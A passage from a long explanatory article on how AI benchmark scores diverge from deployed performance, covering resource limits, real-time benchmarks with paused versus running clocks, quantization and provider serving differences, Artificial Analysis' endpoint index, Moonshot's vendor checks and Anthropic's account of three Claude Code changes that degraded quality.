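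Generous limits are better for measuring ability. Users' machines differ so much that no single tight limit would represent them, and a score under an arbitrary limit would partly measure how well the model happened to suit that limit. Generous limits also make results easier to reproduce. Anthropic's early scores on version 2.0 didn't match the leaderboard, but on version 4.0 Anthropic measured 52.3% for Opus 5 on its own machines, compared with 51.8% on the leaderboard. It still suspects that the choice of container service affects a few tasks.

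Benchmark builders disagree about whether a crash should count against the agent. *AOS-Bench* (2026) tells the agent that it has 8 GB of memory but doesn't enforce the limit. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which asks agents to make programs run faster, gives them between 4 and 32 GB depending on the task. If an agent causes its container to run out of memory, the run still counts, and the grader scores whatever the agent has left behind. Counting such runs is closer to what a user would experience, since a crashed agent is no use even if a larger machine would have prevented the crash. But it measures ability fairly only if the limit is high enough for a competent solution.

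### Small machines and short deadlines

A score on version 4.0 doesn't show how much worse an agent will perform with less memory or time than the test allows. An agent that solves a task in ten minutes gets the same credit as one that takes seven hours. Some tasks also need a graphics processor, according to Terminal-Bench's instructions for running the benchmark, so an ordinary laptop couldn't complete the whole set.

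The leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* lists tokens and cost beside each score, which gives some indication of the resources each model used. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 61.8% and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 58.2%, a difference within the margins of error, but Sonnet used about 13 times as many tokens and cost about 12 times as much. More tokens usually mean a longer wait, but the token and cost totals don't measure memory use.

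Records of individual runs would be more useful. If $n(m,t)$ is the number of tasks an agent solved without ever using more than memory $m$ or taking longer than time $t$, then a user with those limits can expect a score of at least about

$$\frac{n(m,t)}{N},$$

where $N$ is the number of tasks. Suppose an agent solves 38 of the 66 tasks, or 58%, but only 25 of them within an hour and 8 GB. A user who has an hour and 8 GB can then expect about 38%. The true figure could be higher, because an agent that knows about the limits might choose a leaner approach, as some models do on the Bayesian network task. The public records on Harbor include running times, and a tester could record peak memory in the same way that Zheng and colleagues did.

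How much the missing information matters depends on how people use the agent. Eight hours is not a problem for someone who leaves a task running overnight. Anthropic reported that some of its staff who used Mythos Preview interactively found it too slow and got less out of it, while long unsupervised runs brought out more of its coding ability.

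## Agents tested with the clock paused and running

Terminal-Bench sets time limits that run to hours, but nothing in the container changes while the model is thinking. *System1-Arena* (2026) notes that most benchmarks for web agents, text games, customer support and coding also pause in this way. The testing software shows the model the current state of the task, waits for an action, carries it out and shows the new state. A model that takes a minute over every action therefore scores the same as one that makes the same choices in a second, as long as it finishes within the overall time limit.

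In some deployments, a minute spent thinking can affect the outcome. Meanwhile, tickets can sell out, the car ahead can brake, or a chemical reaction can run past the point where someone should have stopped it. To measure how much such delays hurt performance, researchers run the same tasks with the clock paused while the model thinks and again with it running.

### Streaming accuracy

Computer vision researchers measured this problem before language-model agents became common. An object detector draws a box around each object in an image, such as a car or pedestrian. The usual test compares these boxes with the correct ones for that image, however long the detector took. But a self-driving car needs the objects' current positions, and Li, Wang and Ramanan (2020) pointed out in *Towards Streaming Perception* that the objects have moved by the time the detector finishes.

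Their alternative, streaming accuracy, compares the world at each moment with the latest prediction the system has finished. Suppose frame $i$ of a video arrives at time $t_i$ and its correct boxes are $y_i$, while the system finishes its $j$-th prediction, $\hat y_j$, at time $s_j$. The latest prediction available at time $t$ is number $\varphi(t)$, and the streaming loss over $T$ frames is

$$L_{\text{streaming}} = L\big(\{(y_i,\ \hat y_{\varphi(t_i)})\}_{i=1}^{T}\big), \qquad \varphi(t) = \max\{\,j : s_j < t\,\},$$

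where $L$ is the error measure from the usual test. The usual test would pair $y_i$ with the prediction made from frame $i$ itself.

For example, take a car that is 100 pixels wide and moves sideways across the picture at 100 pixels a second. The detector draws perfect boxes but needs 0.7 seconds for each. When the first box appears, the car has moved 70 pixels. That box remains the latest prediction until the next one is ready at 1.4 seconds, when the car is 140 pixels away. Tests measure the fit between two boxes by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover. For boxes of width $w$ that are $d$ pixels apart, the fit is $(w-d)/(w+d)$, so it is 18% at first and soon drops to zero. Even a lenient test requires 50%. A detector that needs 0.057 seconds is never more than about 11 pixels behind, and its fit stays at about 80% or better.

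Li and colleagues tried this on 24 videos of city driving at 30 frames a second. They scored detectors by average precision, a standard measure that runs from 0 to 100. An accurate detector that took 700 milliseconds per frame scored 38.0 in the usual test and 6.2 in the streaming test. A detector fast enough to keep up with every frame scored 6.0 in the streaming test because it missed too many objects. The best compromise between speed and accuracy took 57 milliseconds per frame and scored 12.0.

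The best score rose to 17.8 when the system chose more carefully which frames to process and forecast where each object would be when the result was ready. In a simulation with unlimited graphics processors, the score reached 20.3. Extra processors let the system work on more frames at once, but each frame still takes just as long to process.

### One hundred games with an adjustable clock

*GYM-ANYTHING-RT* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) made a similar comparison for agents that operate a computer through screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. Its benchmark has 100 small games in which things move while the player decides. In one, Rotating On-Screen Keyboard, the player must enter an eight-character code by clicking keys on a keyboard that keeps turning, so a key may have moved by the time the click lands.

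The researchers can run each game at its natural speed, slow it down, or pause it until the model acts. Each game also has a matched version with the same goal, controls and difficulty but no need for quick reactions. In the matched keyboard game, the keys don't move.

At its extra-high effort setting, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 9% of the games at natural speed. It passed 17% when they ran four times slower, 48% at 16 times slower, 57% at 64 times slower and 75% when they paused. The researchers also ran it at low effort under some of these conditions:

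| Condition | Low effort | Extra-high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Natural speed | 8% | 9% |
| 64 times slower | 42% | 57% |
| Paused until the model acts | 58% | 75% |
| Matched versions without time pressure | 58% | 66% |

More thinking helped only when the model had time for it. The higher setting added 8 points on the matched versions, which could be chance with 100 games, but it also added 15 points in the slowed games and 17 in the paused ones. At natural speed it added 1 point, while the average attempt grew from 4.3 to 7.2 minutes and its cost rose from $2.76 to $4.50. Developers usually publish scores from the highest effort setting, which would not be worth the extra cost in games at natural speed.

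When a game is paused, the model also receives three to six consecutive frames, which make movement easier to see, instead of the single screenshot it gets from a running game. This may account for part of the difference between 57% and 75%. The time limit may also account for some of it, since six hours at one sixty-fourth of normal speed is less than six minutes of game time. The rise from 9% to 57% is better evidence that slow responses cause most of the failures, because the model receives single screenshots in the slowed games too.

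The other leading model in the test, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 5% of the games at natural speed and 57% of the matched versions. The clock hardly matters for weak models such as the openly available Qwen3.8-27B, which passed 1% at natural speed and 2% of the matched versions.

One author played 20 of the games at natural speed without having seen them before and passed nine, taking 2.2 minutes on average. This is a small sample from an unusual player, but it shows that the games are possible, though not easy, at human speed.

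The 9% doesn't estimate how well Astra would do at real-time work in general. The researchers designed the games to penalize delay and revised any in which an agent could stop the moving parts or plan every action in advance. They also used Astra to build and check the games, which might affect its scores but would hardly explain why those scores depend so much on whether the clock is running.

### A ranking that depends on the clock

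The model that performs better with the clock paused can lose to a weaker one when the clock is running. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced RealtimeBench, which covers six types of game. Models read a text description of the game and choose from a list of legal moves. They score from 0 to 100 according to how far they get towards a target, such as 85 pieces of food in Snake. The game continues with the previous command until a new one arrives.

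The researchers compared GPT-6.1-sol, which averaged 19 seconds per response, with Jev, a model that only chooses between given options and took about half a second. Each model played ten test tasks per type of game.

| Game | GPT-6.1-sol, paused | Jev, paused | GPT-6.1-sol, running | Jev, running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mario | 48.2 | 29.3 | 6.2 | 21.8 |
| Snake | 42.7 | 39.7 | 0.1 | 15.0 |
| Tetris | 57.1 | 26.7 | 0.0 | 17.7 |
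| Temple (avoiding obstacles) | 43.9 | 25.7 | 0.6 | 10.9 |
| River (steering and shooting) | 38.0 | 41.6 | 0.1 | 8.6 |
| Bird (flying through gaps) | 33.2 | 6.9 | 2.0 | 7.1 |

GPT-6.1-sol won five of the six paused games and lost all six running ones. Its average score fell from about 44 to 1.51, while Jev's fell from about 28 to 13.51. Someone who chose between them by their paused scores would have picked the weaker model for a running game.

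In a recorded game of Snake, a slow response made a safe move harmful. The snake moves one square every 667 milliseconds. At step 201, the model chose to turn left, which was safe at that moment, but its response took 824 milliseconds. By then the snake had moved down a square, so the turn took it into a piece of poisoned decoy food at step 203. GPT-6.1-sol typically took 14 seconds to respond in Snake, or about 21 moves. Its score with the clock running corresponds to one piece of food in ten games, compared with about 36 pieces per game with the clock paused.

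Speed alone doesn't win these games. The fastest model tested, JevK5, responded in a quarter of a second and averaged 7.42. StartLux 27B had the highest average, 16.62, and took 0.82 seconds to respond.

### Counting tokens instead of seconds

Another research group gave its benchmark almost the same name, with a hyphen. Tang, Yang and colleagues' *Realtime-Bench* (2026) has 50 tasks: 20 games and 30 web tasks, such as winning an auction before it closes. Models work from screenshots with the clickable elements marked, and either pass or fail each task.

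A test in real time partly measures the provider's servers, so Tang and colleagues added a clock that advances with the number of tokens the model writes. If the model gets $f$ screenshots per simulated second, and $B$ tokens take up the interval between two screenshots, then a response of $n$ tokens delays the action by

$$\Delta t = \frac{n}{Bf}.$$

In the main tests, $f$ was 1 and $B$ was 64, so every 64 tokens counted as one second. In a game of Gomoku with 10 seconds per move, Gemini 3.8 Flash kept rechecking coordinates and wrote 1,501 tokens. This took 12.5 seconds in real time, so the model missed its move. On the token clock, the same response would have counted as 23.5 seconds.

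| Model and effort | Paused | Token clock | Real time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, low | 62% | 44% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 5, high | 70% | 30% | 14% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 60% | 54% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high | 70% | 34% | 24% |

Both models scored higher with high effort when the clock paused, but lower under either running clock. This reversal is common but not universal. On the token clock, Kimi K3's score rose from 24% to 36% with more effort. In real time, Tang and colleagues ran nine models three times at each effort setting. High effort lowered the average scores of six models by up to 7 points and raised the other three by at most slightly more than 1 point. With 50 tasks, many of these differences could be due to chance, but Opus 5's drop of more than 40 points from paused to real time is too large for that.

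The token clock makes comparisons between models fairer because a busy server doesn't affect it, but it can also hide delays that customers would notice. At low effort, Gemini 3.8 Flash lost 6 points on the token clock and 32 in real time. Most of the real-time loss therefore came from delays that the token count doesn't capture, perhaps in the network or in processing the screenshots.

GPT-6 Astra had the best real-time result, an average of about 43% at high effort. That is far above its 9% in Gym-Anything-RT, so the effect of delay depends heavily on how fast the chosen tasks change.

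With the clock running, people did better than agents in games but worse on web tasks. Tang and colleagues recruited 27 people online to try the same tasks. The participants passed 72.0% of the games, compared with 31.7% for the best agent, but 7.3% of the web tasks, compared with 52.2% for Astra. In the games, the participants acted every 0.87 seconds on average, while the agents took between 2.9 and 11.1 seconds. The researchers think the agents did better on the web tasks because they worked out detailed, unfamiliar rules more quickly.

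### Deadlines that remove the best answers

Some systems have a fixed deadline and take a default action if no answer arrives in time. In *Late but Valuable*, Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026) simulated an automated laboratory in which a model decides whether to accept or reject a sample. If the answer is late, the laboratory rejects the sample. Accepting a good sample earns 1 point, accepting a bad one loses 1 point, and rejecting a sample brings only a tiny deduction for removing it.

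A tester might multiply the share of answers that arrive on time by the average value of an answer. This works only if late answers are worth as much as punctual ones. If a share $t$ of the answers arrives on time, and punctual and late answers are worth $v_{\text{on}}$ and $v_{\text{late}}$ on average, the calculation overstates the result by

$$t(1-t)(v_{\text{late}} - v_{\text{on}}).$$

Suppose half the answers arrive on time, and on-time answers are worth 0.05 and late ones 0.35. The average answer is worth 0.2, so the tester halves that to account for lateness and predicts 0.1 per decision. The laboratory actually gets 0.025 per decision, because only the on-time answers count.

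The researchers found this pattern when they gave 1,200 decisions to Claude Haiku 5.5 with its thinking mode on and a deadline of 2.1 seconds. Late answers were worth about 0.25 and punctual ones about 0.05, so the simple calculation predicted about twice the value the model delivered. Answers with more than 400 tokens of thinking were worth 0.53 on average, but none arrived in time. On ARC-AGI-1, by contrast, the answers that o3 failed to return were probably worse than the rest.

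The effect of a running clock depends on whether the model needs to think. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made good decisions without much thought, and Barazandeh and colleagues did not detect any benefit from more thinking or any harm from the deadline.

Whether an answer arrives in time also depends on how busy the server is, an effect that a tester with a server to themselves wouldn't see. The researchers ran a small open model on one graphics processor and compared bursts of 8 and 56 requests. With the larger bursts, the server's total output per second tripled, but each answer came more slowly. In thinking mode, 79.2% of answers met a 45-second deadline with the smaller bursts, but only 1.4% did with the larger ones.

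For agents that move around, a late response can also be dangerous. *RT-Safe* (2026) tested eight models on 36 difficult navigation tasks in a simulated environment. Going from medium to higher effort made every model slower and worsened its safety score, although four of them covered more of the route per decision.

### Code, faster helpers and training

In its main experiment, Gym-Anything-RT doesn't allow agents to write code. When Aggarwal and Welleck lifted the ban, Astra's pass rate at natural speed rose from 9% to 31%. For the rotating keyboard, Astra wrote a script that found each key in the screenshots and clicked it within 200 milliseconds, much faster than the model could respond. The 9% is therefore too low for an agent that can run code, as many deployed agents can. However, some of Astra's scripts failed, and 31% is still well below the 75% of games it passed without code when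 the clock was paused.

Another approach is to divide the work between a slow model and a fast one. In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) had one model plan continuously while a second read its unfinished reasoning and chose a move before each deadline. When they cut the time per move from 32,000 tokens to 4,000, the planning model's score when working alone fell from 0.92 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the pair's score fell from 0.90 to 0.58. The pair also did better than either model alone when the researchers measured time in minutes instead of tokens. But that test allowed six minutes per move, so it provides little evidence about tasks that need an answer within a second.

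The slow model can also do its work before a game starts. Pan and colleagues had GPT-6.1-sol study Jev's failures between games, test corrections in paused games and write new instructions for Jev. This raised Jev's average score in running games from 13.51 to 24.19, still below the 28 it had scored in paused games with its original instructions. This method requires practice games that the slow model can stop and repeat, which a physical process may not allow.

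Training may be part of the problem, because an agent gains nothing by thinking faster if thinking takes no time. *Engagement Process* (2026) trained an agent to choose between five modes of thinking, from fast to slow. When thinking took no time in training, the agent chose the slowest mode in more than 93% of episodes and missed 79% of its deadlines once the clock ran. An agent trained with a running clock chose the slowest mode 21% of the time and missed no deadlines.

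Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, found something similar with a small language model that played Frogger and Snake. When they cut the time between moves from 400 tokens to 50, the model trained in paused games lost at least 97% of its reward. The same model trained with a running clock that gradually sped up lost 18% on the kinds of task it had practised and 31% on new ones. Nobody has shown that training with a running clock works for the largest models, but the result suggests that their poor performance under that condition is partly due to how they were trained.

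Simply making the model faster helps as well, although the changes companies make to cut waiting can affect the quality of the answers.

### Work that stands still and work that doesn't

All these agent results come from games and simulations, so they show that delay can greatly reduce performance but don't measure the loss in any particular deployment. In much office work, delay doesn't make the agent's answer worse. Schneider and colleagues say that the world naturally stays still in coding and most computer use. A spreadsheet or a program doesn't change while the agent thinks, so a benchmark that pauses fairly tests whether the agent gets the task right, though users may dislike the wait.

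The tests are closer to auctions, sales of scarce tickets, driving, robots and laboratory processes. Some laboratory reactions have to stop after 35 seconds, for example. What matters is how often the situation changes compared with how long the agent takes. If relevant changes come at random, once every $T$ seconds on average, the chance that nothing has changed during a response of $L$ seconds is

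$$e^{-L/T}.$$

Astra takes about four seconds on average to respond in Realtime-Bench. The chance that nothing changes during a four-second response is 2% if changes come once a second on average, 94% if they come once a minute and 99.9% if they come once an hour. Even at one change a minute, a long task can be risky, because the chance of getting through 30 such responses without a change is only about 14%. Many changes do no harm if the agent notices them and adjusts.

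Agents don't always notice changes that happen while they work. In one of the web tasks that Tang and colleagues built, the agent had to close two cancelled cruises so that nobody could book them. GPT-5.6 Sol closed both, but after 100 seconds an order update reopened one. Six seconds later, the model received a screenshot showing the change, but it waited another ten seconds and moved on, leaving the cruise open for booking. A faster model could have made the same mistake, and a test in which nothing changes by itself would not have revealed it.

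## The same model as customers receive it

A company can make a model faster or cheaper to run by storing its numbers less precisely, cutting off long answers or lowering the default reasoning effort. The model keeps its name, so customers may choose it for a benchmark score that the version they get would not reach. This has happened with models that many companies run from the same published files, and with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code.

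### One model from many providers

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that the model learned in training. Any company with suitable hardware can then run the model and sell access to it. Fifteen providers offer OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, for example. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) measured such services in late 2025. Providers' listed prices for the same model tended to be similar, while speed, error handling and the length of text a service accepted varied more. The study didn't measure whether the answers were equally good.

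An earlier audit, *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025), compared the answers themselves. It tested 31 endpoints that nine providers ran in the summer of 2024 for four of Meta's Llama models. For each prompt, it collected ten completions from each endpoint and ten from Meta's original weights, then counted how often two completions had the same character in the same position. An endpoint failed if completions from the same source matched more often than completions from different sources, by more than chance would explain. Eleven endpoints failed. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from the original about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

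A failed test shows only that the answers differ, which doesn't necessarily mean they are worse. On coding tasks, the size of the difference was only moderately correlated with the change in accuracy. A pass is also weak evidence that nothing has changed, because in simulations this test detected 8-bit quantization of Llama 3.1 8B only 7% of the time.

### What rounding costs

Quantization saves memory by storing each weight with fewer bits. A model with $N$ weights of $b$ bits each needs

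$$\frac{N \times b}{8}\ \text{bytes},$$

since a byte has eight bits. For 120 billion weights, that is 240 GB at 16 bits, 120 GB at 8 bits and 60 GB at 4 bits. Nvidia's H100, a common AI processor, has 80 GB of memory, so the 4-bit version fits on one processor. The 16-bit version would fill three and leave no room for the text the model is working on. Smaller weights also take less time to read from memory, which speeds up the answers.

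Storing a model's weights in fewer bits means rounding them. With 4 bits, a weight can take only 16 values. Suppose these are −0.8, −0.7 and so on up to 0.7. A weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2, −0.518 becomes −0.5 and 0.371 becomes 0.4. If the model multiplies each weight by an input of 1 and adds the results, it gets 0.1 instead of 0.087. The errors partly cancel in this sum, as they often do when a model adds up thousands of products. With 8 bits there are 256 values, 0.00625 apart over the same range, so 0.234 becomes 0.23125. Real formats reduce the error further by choosing a separate range for each small group of weights.

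Rounding errors of this size rarely change which token the model picks next unless two tokens are almost equally likely.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, measured the effect on three models' accuracy, using more than 20,000 benchmark questions for each. They also tested an 8-bit cache. The cache holds the model's intermediate results for the text so far and takes up a lot of memory in long conversations.

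| Points lost compared with 16 bits | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B | Mistral Small 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit floating-point weights | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| 8-bit integer weights | 0.02 | 0.61 | not tested |
| 8-bit cache | 0.79 | 0.29 | not tested |
| 4-bit weights | 1.73 | 39.46 | 0.87 |

A software fault probably caused the 39-point loss. When the researchers spot-checked the same 4-bit files in a different program, the model's score dropped much less. Apart from that case, 8-bit storage lowered scores by less than 1 point and 4-bit storage by less than 2.

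To detect such small losses, Kübler and colleagues looked only at the questions that one version got right and the other got wrong. If the original alone is right on $b$ questions and the quantized version alone is right on $c$, the loss is $(b-c)/N$, where $N$ is now the number of questions. If neither version is better, each disagreement is like a fair coin toss. For the smaller Llama model, the version with the 8-bit cache differed from the original on about 2,280 of 25,282 questions. The original was right on roughly 1,240 of these and the quantized version on 1,040. A fair coin tossed that many times would split this unevenly only about twice in 100,000 tries, so the loss of 0.79 points is almost certainly real.

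An unchanged average can also hide changes in individual answers. In *Exact on Paper*, Rane (2026) gave 3,380 questions to a small Qwen model. An 8-bit cache barely affected its accuracy, but 3.4% of its answers switched between right and wrong. Compared with one of the original runs, 63 answers became right and 61 became wrong. Changing only the order of the questions switched about half as many (1.7%). A company that has checked particular answers by hand may need to check them again after its provider changes the precision, even if the benchmark score stays the same.

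Storing a model's weights in 4 bits need not reduce its accuracy if the developer prepares the model for that format. OpenAI released most of gpt-oss-120b's weights in a 4-bit format, so a provider that uses this format is running the original model.

### Limits, templates and defaults

The software and settings around the weights can lower a model's performance more than careful quantization does. A provider may limit the length of a response, and a reasoning model that reaches the limit before it finishes reasoning never gives an answer. A chat model also depends on a template, which combines the conversation into one text and adds markers where each speaker's turn begins. If a marker is missing or extra, the model receives text unlike what it was trained on.

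Providers also choose the default sampling settings. Besides temperature, these include top-p, which limits the model's choice of the next token to the most likely ones. At 0.95, the model chooses from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 95%. A model tuned for one combination of settings may do worse with another.

In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) tested five open-weight models, changing only the program that ran them and keeping the type of processor, weights, prompts and main settings the same. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a small DeepSeek model scored 78.5% with a standard research program and 61.9% with Ollama, which many people use to run models on their own computers.

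Two of Ollama's defaults explain most of this gap. Ollama added a marker to the start of the prompt, and removing it raised the score by 7.4 points. Ollama also applied a repetition penalty, which makes the model less likely to reuse tokens already in the text. This can harm calculations, which have to repeat numbers. Turning the penalty off raised the score by 11.7 points. The two gains add up to more than the 16.6-point gap, so they probably overlap.

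Other models were much less sensitive. For each of the three Qwen3 models in the study, the best and worst programs differed by less than 0.4 points on the same problems. But readers of research papers often can't tell which program produced a score. Pape and colleagues found 2,257 recent papers that ran open-weight models locally and came without code, and only 36% of these named the program.

Commercial services have had similar faults. In August 2025, gpt-oss-120b scored 93.3% on a mathematics competition through most of the providers that Artificial Analysis tested, but only 80.0% through Microsoft's Azure. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) quotes a Microsoft employee, who explained that Azure was running an old version of its serving software that ignored the customer's effort setting and ran every request at medium effort. Customers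 who had asked for high effort had no obvious way to see that they weren't getting it. Microsoft updated the software, and Azure's score rose to 93.3% within days.

### The Endpoint Accuracy Index

A year later, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models and services, launched the Endpoint Accuracy Index to measure such differences regularly. The company runs the official weights on its own machines, at the precision the developer recommends, and compares every provider's endpoint with this reference deployment. *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* describes the three tests: 500 tasks in which the model has to call software tools, 250 difficult exam questions, and 25 questions about document sets of around 100,000 tokens. The company repeats each test 3 to 25 times to reduce chance variation.

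If an endpoint gets a share $a_k$ of test $k$ right and the reference gets $r_k$, then

$$\text{index} = \frac{100\%}{3}\left(\frac{a_1}{r_1} + \frac{a_2}{r_2} + \frac{a_3}{r_3}\right).$$

An endpoint counts as equal to the reference if the 95% confidence interval around its index includes 100%.

The average can hide a serious problem in one area. Some gpt-oss-120b endpoints scored 22% on the tool tasks, compared with 37% for the reference, because providers differ in how they read and format tool calls. An endpoint with only this fault would still have an index of about 86%, although it would be a poor choice for running an agent.

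In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* listed indexes from 78% for Google Vertex to 104% for Amazon Bedrock. Ten of the 15 providers reached at least 97%. For GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z AI, Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 (Max) APIプロバイダーのベンチマークと分析*, a page in Japanese, gives results for 11 endpoints, from 73% to 100%. Eight providers have a result for both models:

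| Provider | gpt-oss-120b | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nebius | 102% | 100% |
| CoreWeave | 100% | 97% |
| Baseten | 100% | 93% |
| DeepInfra | 98% | 73% |
| Scaleway | 98% | 75% |
| Parasail | 97% | 98% |
| Novita | 93% | 98% |
| Together AI | 81% | 97% |

A provider may run one model well and another badly, so its name is a poor guide to quality. The number of bits is also a poor guide, since Nebius and DeepInfra both offer GLM-5.2 in a 4-bit format. For GLM-5.2, the limit on output was a more important cause of low scores. The endpoints with the tightest limits scored at most half as much as the reference on the exam questions. For both models, the lowest-scoring endpoints wrote roughly half as many tokens as the reference. Like the low-effort runs of o3, they used less test-time compute, but the customer hadn't chosen this.

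Higher prices did not guarantee better answers either. An average task with gpt-oss-120b cost $0.35 at Together AI, which had an index of 81%, and $0.12 at Crusoe, which had 100%. The index leaves out reliability, which Artificial Analysis measures separately. DeepInfra reached 98% for gpt-oss-120b, but 31.6% of requests to it failed with an error, a timeout or a refusal because of heavy traffic.

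At the launch in August, most endpoints for a third model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, matched the reference, so large differences between providers are not inevitable. The losses may also be smaller in everyday work, because the tests contain a high share of difficult questions. The results also go out of date. Amazon had one of the lowest scores for gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 and the highest index in November 2026.

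### Moonshot's checks for its own models

Developers of open-weight models have reason to care about these differences, because users may blame the model for a provider's mistakes. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that develops the Kimi models, received frequent reports of unexpected benchmark scores. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes many of these to wrong sampling settings. Moonshot then enforced a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 for thinking mode on its own service. But when it tested other providers, it found widespread differences that the settings didn't explain.

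Moonshot responded with the Kimi Vendor Verifier, a set of six checks for different faults. The first tests whether a provider enforces the sampling settings, and the others don't start until it passes. Two use images, including a five-minute test of reading text in pictures. A fourth uses competition mathematics problems, because their long answers reveal cache and quantization errors that short answers can hide. The fifth compares when the model decides to call a tool and checks whether its calls have the right format. The last is a full coding test. All six take about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each.

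Small faults in tool calls are worth checking for separately because an agent makes so many calls. If 2% of calls fail, the chance that an agent gets through 50 calls without a failure is $0.98^{50}$, or 36%.

Moonshot's post gives scores for its own service, such as 98.4% on the mathematics problems, but none for other providers, so it doesn't show how large the differences were. The company planned a public leaderboard to show them. Moonshot also has a conflict of interest, because it sells access to Kimi in competition with the providers it tests. Publishing the checks helps, since a provider can run most of them itself, but Moonshot has not released the coding test.

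### Three changes to Claude Code

When only the developer runs a model, customers can't compare providers, and they may not know when the product around the model has changed. In March and April 2026, many programmers complained that Claude Code had become worse. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) describes an analysis attributed to Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. The analysis found that Claude Code had begun reading less code before editing it, making more mistakes and needing more help from the user. Some users suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power and was saving it by making Claude Code worse, which the company denied.

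Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product. The changes did not affect the API, which gives developers direct access to the model, so a benchmark run through the API would not have shown the problem.

| Change | In force | Deliberate or a fault | Loss that Anthropic published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Deliberate | No figure |
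| Earlier reasoning discarded on every turn | March 26 to April 10 | Fault in a deliberate change | No figure |
| Limit on the length of responses | April 16 to April 20 | Deliberate, with an unexpected cost | 3% on one evaluation |

Anthropic made the first change because Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long at high effort that the program seemed to have frozen. In its tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results but much shorter waits on most tasks, and it would use up customers' allowances more slowly. Claude Code explained the new default in an on-screen message, and users could change it back. Most kept the default, even after Anthropic made the setting easier to see. Nolan reports that some subscribers who used Claude through its desktop app or through Cowork, a related product, couldn't change it at all.

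The default therefore determined the performance most customers got. After more complaints, Anthropic made high effort the default again, and it set an even higher default for the newer Opus 4.7. Users who want faster answers now have to select a lower setting.

The second change was meant to make returning to an old session cheaper and faster. While someone is working, Anthropic keeps the processed conversation in a temporary store so that the model doesn't have to read it all again at every turn. After a period of inactivity, the system deletes this copy, and the model has to process the whole conversation again at the next request. Anthropic decided to shorten the conversation at that point by removing the model's old reasoning from any session that had been idle for more than an hour.

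The program should have deleted the earlier reasoning once, but a fault made it do so at every turn for the rest of the session, keeping only the latest block. Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code to fix a bug, goes to lunch and comes back to continue. The model still has a record of which files it changed, but it soon loses its reasons for changing them, so it may repeat a search or undo a sensible decision. If the programmer sends a message while the model is using a tool, it loses even the reasoning from the current turn. The repeated deletions also stopped the system from reusing its stored copy, which Anthropic believes is why some customers reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

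GPT-5.6 Sol scored much lower on the ARC-AGI-3 games with a scaffold that discarded its reasoning, which suggests that losing reasoning can greatly reduce performance. But those results come from a different model on a different kind of task, so they can't replace a measurement of Claude Code.

The third change was an instruction in the system prompt, the standing text that a product adds to every conversation. Opus 4.7 tended to write a lot, so Anthropic told it to use at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in its final response, unless the task needed more detail. The company saw no loss of quality in several weeks of testing. It later ran a broader set of evaluations, removing the lines of the prompt one at a time, and found that this instruction had lowered performance on one evaluation by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the instruction at once. It doesn't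 name the evaluation or say whether the 3% means percentage points.

### Why the tests missed the problems

The three changes affected different users at different times, so the complaints didn't form a clear pattern. Someone who used Opus 4.6 throughout could have had the lower effort alone for three weeks, then the missing reasoning as well, then neither, and then the length limit. Anthropic started looking into the complaints in early March but at first found them hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback.

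The fault with the reasoning was especially hard to find because it appeared only after a break of more than an hour. If a share $f$ of sessions includes such a break, and the fault lowers the success rate in those sessions by $L$ percentage points, the average over all sessions falls by $f \times L$. With breaks in 10% of sessions and a loss of 20 points, the average falls by 2 points. A benchmark that runs every task in a new session without a break has $f = 0$, so it would show no loss however many times the tester ran it.

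The fault also got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and Anthropic's own staff, who use Claude Code in their work. Many of them were using a version for testing new features rather than the public one. Two unrelated experiments made the fault harder to reproduce, and one of these hid it in most command-line sessions even when Anthropic tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. When it later ran its automated reviewer on the faulty code, the reviewer found the fault with Opus 4.7 and access to all the relevant code, but not with Opus 4.6.

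The length limit was a more ordinary testing problem, because none of the first evaluations revealed the loss. Given the variation that Bjarnason and colleagues measured, detecting a 3-point drop would also take about four runs of each version.

Without figures for the first two changes, it's impossible to tell how far Claude Code's performance fell or which change did the most harm. The three changes also may not explain every complaint. The decline in Laurenzo's analysis started in late February, before the first change. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that the analysis had probably misread some of the data, because Anthropic had hidden the full reasoning from users without reducing it. A research manager at Microsoft complained of careless work even at maximum effort, which the lower default can't explain, though the missing reasoning might.

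Anthropic now plans to have more of its staff use the same version as customers, which should help it notice faults like the second one. It will also run a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changes the system prompt, and gradually introduce any change that might reduce quality. Better tests would not have prevented the first change, since Anthropic already knew that medium effort gave slightly worse results but misjudged how much its customers would mind.

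## Code that passes tests and code that maintainers accept

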